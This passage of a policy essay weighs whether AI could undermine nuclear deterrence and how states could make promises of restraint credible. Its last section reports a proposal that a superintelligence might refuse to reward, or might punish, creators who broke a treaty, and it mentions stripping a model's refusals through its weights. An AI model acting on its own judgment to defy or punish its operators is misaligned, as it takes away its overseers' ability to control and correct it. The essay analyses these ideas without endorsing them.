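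Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more doubtful. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explained why AI may not make submarines easy to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and blocks most radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. The defender would also respond, for example by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would have to find every submarine at once. If each of ten submarines had an independent 95 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding all ten would be about 60 per cent.

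Leaders would need great confidence before attempting a first strike. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do unacceptable damage. Russia deploys about 1,700 long-range warheads, so 5 per cent would be about 85. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, notes that nobody can rehearse a first strike or a large malware attack on the real target. A president who relied on a model to locate every launcher would risk losing cities to retaliation if it had missed any.

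AI may also help the side that is hiding. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that it could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine". Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are simple, old technology and that states could protect them further, for instance by letting more people order a launch. They also describe desperate measures, such as a hidden stockpile that a state would detonate on its own territory to disrupt the world's climate. Such protections might preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a nuclear power may expect to lose its weapons well before a rival can destroy them, because the technology appears to be heading that way.

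Much depends on whether the other side has time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, imagines that the United States had acquired working intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could protect their forces, and the Soviets to attack before it was too late. The post argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to adapt, but automated research might change this. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could alter her conclusion. Delaney argues that the size of the gap matters, not who first reaches some threshold, so a rival that stays only slightly behind would probably keep its power.

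States that obeyed a training ban would have to adapt with older models and defence industries that still work at human speed. They would have some warning, because nobody can launch thousands of satellites or interceptors unnoticed. A cyberattack on nuclear command networks would give much less warning, but it is also the attack the possessor could be least sure would work before trying it. Over a year or two, the doubts about a disarming strike seem stronger than the case for one, but they are much less reassuring if only one side uses advanced AI for ten years.

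Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it protects only some of a state's interests. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still cannot force Russia to give up what it values most. In his view, the outcome of disputes between nuclear states depends less on who is stronger than on who is willing to run a greater risk. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* also finds serious flaws in the logic and evidence for the claim that nuclear superiority wins crises. But Goldstein and Salib expect a state with sole control of AGI to win proxy wars and expand its influence where its nuclear rivals have less at stake. In their view, a country that loses the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but not police the world. Promises to defend allies without nuclear weapons would be tested first.

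Horowitz (2026) also concludes that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on whether states keep the ability to strike back. The deterring states can do a lot to preserve that ability without interfering with the possessor's model, by dispersing launchers, protecting command links and watching for signs of a large anti-submarine programme.

### The promises that a threat needs

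The possessor needs to know what will happen if it does not use the model, as well as what will happen if it does. Libya's experience shows why it might doubt a promise of safety in return for restraint. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him, and North Korea's government publicly called the disarmament a trick to make Libya easier to invade. NATO acted because Gaddafi was attacking his own people, not because of his old weapons, but another ruler may not be reassured by that.

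The possessor also has reason to fear that power will shift against it. If it leaves its model unused for five years while other countries' economies and lawful AI improve, it may no longer be strong enough to make them keep their promises. The deterring states could reassure it by leaving its conventional defences intact and by relaxing sanctions in stages, so that it can stop cooperating if they stop. They would have to keep their promises, because attacking a possessor that had refrained would give the next one a reason to use its model early.

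The possessor's promise to other states is harder to make believable. It may pledge not to use the model to dominate them, but if those states doubt the pledge, they may attack first. The United States would face nearly the same problem in reassuring its rivals. Patell and Guest call their solution restraint, meaning that the country would decide not to threaten other states' existence even if it could, and would find ways to convince them of this.

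Besides the power shift, there is what they call a type shift, a change in what a government wants. A cautious president may lose an election to an aggressive one, or become more aggressive as domination starts to look possible. Suppose a rival would lose *L* if the other state dominated it and *W* if it fought a preventive war now. If it believes the peaceful government has a probability *s* of turning aggressive, it will attack when

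*sL* > *W*, or *s* > *W*/*L*

With invented values of 200 for *L* and 20 for *W*, a risk above 10 per cent is enough to provoke an attack. Even a sincere government can therefore provoke one, because its rival worries about the next government.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

A state can make a promise more believable by tying a loss to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of loss, according to when the state bears it and whether it depends on what the state does later.

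| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save money? | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | A dominant state may not care |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Money spent on a programme to make models respect foreign sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay it too |
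| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | The yearly expense of continuing that programme | The same |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover some or all of it | Yes | A deposit that it loses if it breaks the promise | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk costs often make threats believable. A state that mobilises troops shows that it cares enough about a dispute to spend money on it, and a state that was bluffing might not. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs don't make promises of restraint believable in the same way. Peaceful and aggressive states both want to avoid a preventive war, but an aggressive state gains more by avoiding it because it also gets the chance to dominate everyone later. It will therefore spend at least as much as a peaceful state to look peaceful.

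Their appendix proves this with a simple game. Suppose either kind of state would lose *W* in a preventive war, and the aggressive kind would gain *G* from domination. The peaceful state will accept a cost of up to *W* to prevent the war. The aggressive state will accept up to *G* + *W*, because it would otherwise lose *W* and miss out on *G*. If *W* is 20 and *G* is 100, the limits are 20 and 120, so the aggressive state will accept any cost that the peaceful state would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Neither kind of cost depends on whether the state keeps its promise, so neither gives it a reason to do so.

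Tying hands can work even if nobody learns whether the state that made the promise is aggressive or peaceful. If the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds *G*, an aggressive state will behave like a peaceful one. But domination could be enormously valuable, and a damaged reputation, the usual penalty, may no longer matter. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might not need those dealings. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but that it would probably not be enough by itself.

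Patell and Guest say a record of restraint makes promises more believable. The possessor of a prohibited model has no such record, so its pledge would need stronger support than the same pledge from a state that had kept its word.

### What escrow might add

Escrow means that a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement, as a lawyer may hold a house buyer's deposit. Losing the deposit is a material penalty, so it does not depend on whether voters or foreign governments still have any influence over the state. The deposit could in principle be large enough to outweigh any gain from breaking the agreement.

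Patell and Guest find three problems with using a deposit to secure a state's promise. First, the state might wait until it had its deposit back and then break the promise. They suggest using a deposit that the state can benefit from without ever getting it back. For example, the state could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if the state broke its promise. Second, nobody knows how large the deposit should be, since one that seems vast today may be trivial to a state made rich by AI. The parties could increase it as the economy grew or use things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Third, the state might use its new power to take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the state would have to strike its victim and the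 holder at the same time to recover it.

Remote chips held as a deposit would suit a possessor fairly well, because it could use them for medicine, weather forecasting and other lawful work. It would lose them if it ran the prohibited model, and the host would have to check that nobody loaded that model onto the deposited chips. A possessor with plenty of chips at home would have less to lose, and it might fear that the host would confiscate the deposit on a pretext. It would probably insist on a neutral host, which would have to be willing to anger a very powerful state.

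Patell and Guest also suggest automatic degradation, in which a device would lock or destroy some of a state's important assets if that state launched a first strike. For example, a switch could cut the power to the state's military data centres. This needs no third party, but rivals might fake the signal that triggers the device, and the state could build new systems that the device can't reach.

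### Removing the option

A state could try to make its promise impossible to break, instead of attaching a penalty to breaking it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that refuse to use them even when their operator asks. In 1987, Eric Drexler described a related idea, the active shield, in which weapons would work only for defence. A missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, or fire only after detecting an attack. The first rule is easier to enforce because a missile's sensors can establish its location more reliably than they can establish who started a war.

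Patell and Guest describe several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably. A rival would need proof that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless system could contribute to research that someone else turned into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same restrictions. The possessor also has the model's weights, and so could cheaply remove its trained refusals. A guarantee of this kind would have to rely on the hardware, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that suitable chips may take several years to develop.

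Their more ordinary proposals include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, giving Congress more control over secret weapons programmes, and requiring the president to consult it before using force. The wording of a consultation requirement would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces for more than a week, which might exclude a first strike by AI-controlled weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour. New rules about secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming. An authoritarian possessor would have few comparable institutions, and other states would have little reason to trust any it created for this purpose.

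None of these measures has to remove all doubt. Patell and Guest stress that rivals are unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would abuse it. Suppose a rival puts the chances at 30, 50 and 40 per cent. Multiplied together, they give a 6 per cent risk of abuse, which is below the 10 per cent that justified a preventive war in the earlier example. If the rival becomes certain of the first two, the risk rises to 40 per cent, and the United States would have to cut the chance of abuse to a quarter of what it was to bring the risk back to 10 per cent. These numbers are invented too, but they show why promises are easier to make before a model has proved its power, since finishing the model removes some of the doubt that would have protected its possessor.

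### Mazarr's alternative to threats of attack

Mazarr would rely less on threats. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so he doubts that any single moment would give one country absolute control. He thinks the likelier danger is a series of separate emergencies, such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, or a model that causes harm without orders. Threatening to bomb Chinese or American data centres would help with few of these. He also thinks such threats would fail in the case that matters most, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

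Mazarr calls his mix of mutual promises, intelligence and resilience "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also show restraint with their new capabilities and work together on dangers they both fear, such as biological terrorism. Mazarr admits that leaders who believed in a sudden, decisive shift might still act rashly, but he thinks they would see that the change was gradual and that this would calm them. He cites reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a sudden shift.

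Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in their scenario of mutual sabotage, which they consider stable only while AI projects remain visible and vulnerable. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities so that a first strike can't destroy them all, which would make projects less vulnerable and in part less visible. This would protect the deterring states, but if the possessor of a prohibited model did the same, other states would find it harder to see what the model was doing or to interrupt an attack.

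His promise not to attack AI programmes would also need an exception. A coalition could promise never to strike a data centre merely for holding or training a model, but reserve the right to strike one that was running an attack. This would give the possessor some protection and let the coalition keep the one response that can stop a use in progress. In an ambiguous case, the two sides would disagree about whether the exception applied and would have little time to resolve the disagreement.

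### A model that refuses to reward its owner

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 13 October 2026) proposes that the AI itself, as well as governments, might discourage states from breaking an agreement. If governments and the public agreed widely enough in advance that treachery is unacceptable, a future superintelligence with roughly human values would learn this from its training data. When it discovered that its creators had built it in violation of an agreement, it might refuse to give them the advantage they had hoped for, or even punish them. A state that expected this would have less reason to cheat.

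The agreement would need no inspectors or new institutions. Its only provision would be that AI systems should try to uphold whatever treaties and norms people broadly accept, with the specific rules left for later. A model's creators could hardly keep such a well-known idea out of its training data. Even if the deterring states knew none of the possessor's secrets and had no access to its computers, the possessor would still have to wonder whether its own model would try to uphold those treaties and norms.

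Manheim acknowledges that the system might serve whoever runs it and not care about their earlier promises. He replies that building such a system would be even more foolish, since its creators could not trust it either, and he claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally". A rough calculation supports this limited claim. If a state expects to gain 100 units but sees a 10 per cent chance that its model will withhold all of them, its expected gain falls to 90. If the model would also impose a loss of 200 units when it withheld the gains, the expected gain falls to 70, which would still tempt many governments.

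The possessor could further reduce the risk of disobedience by testing the model on scenarios involving broken treaties and retraining it until it obeyed. Manheim's proposal therefore works best against a state that does not think of this or cannot tell whether the retraining succeeded. It also requires a model capable enough to defy its owner, but a prohibited model might be dangerous long before it reaches that point. A government might even prefer a model whose obedience does not depend on whether the government keeps its promises.
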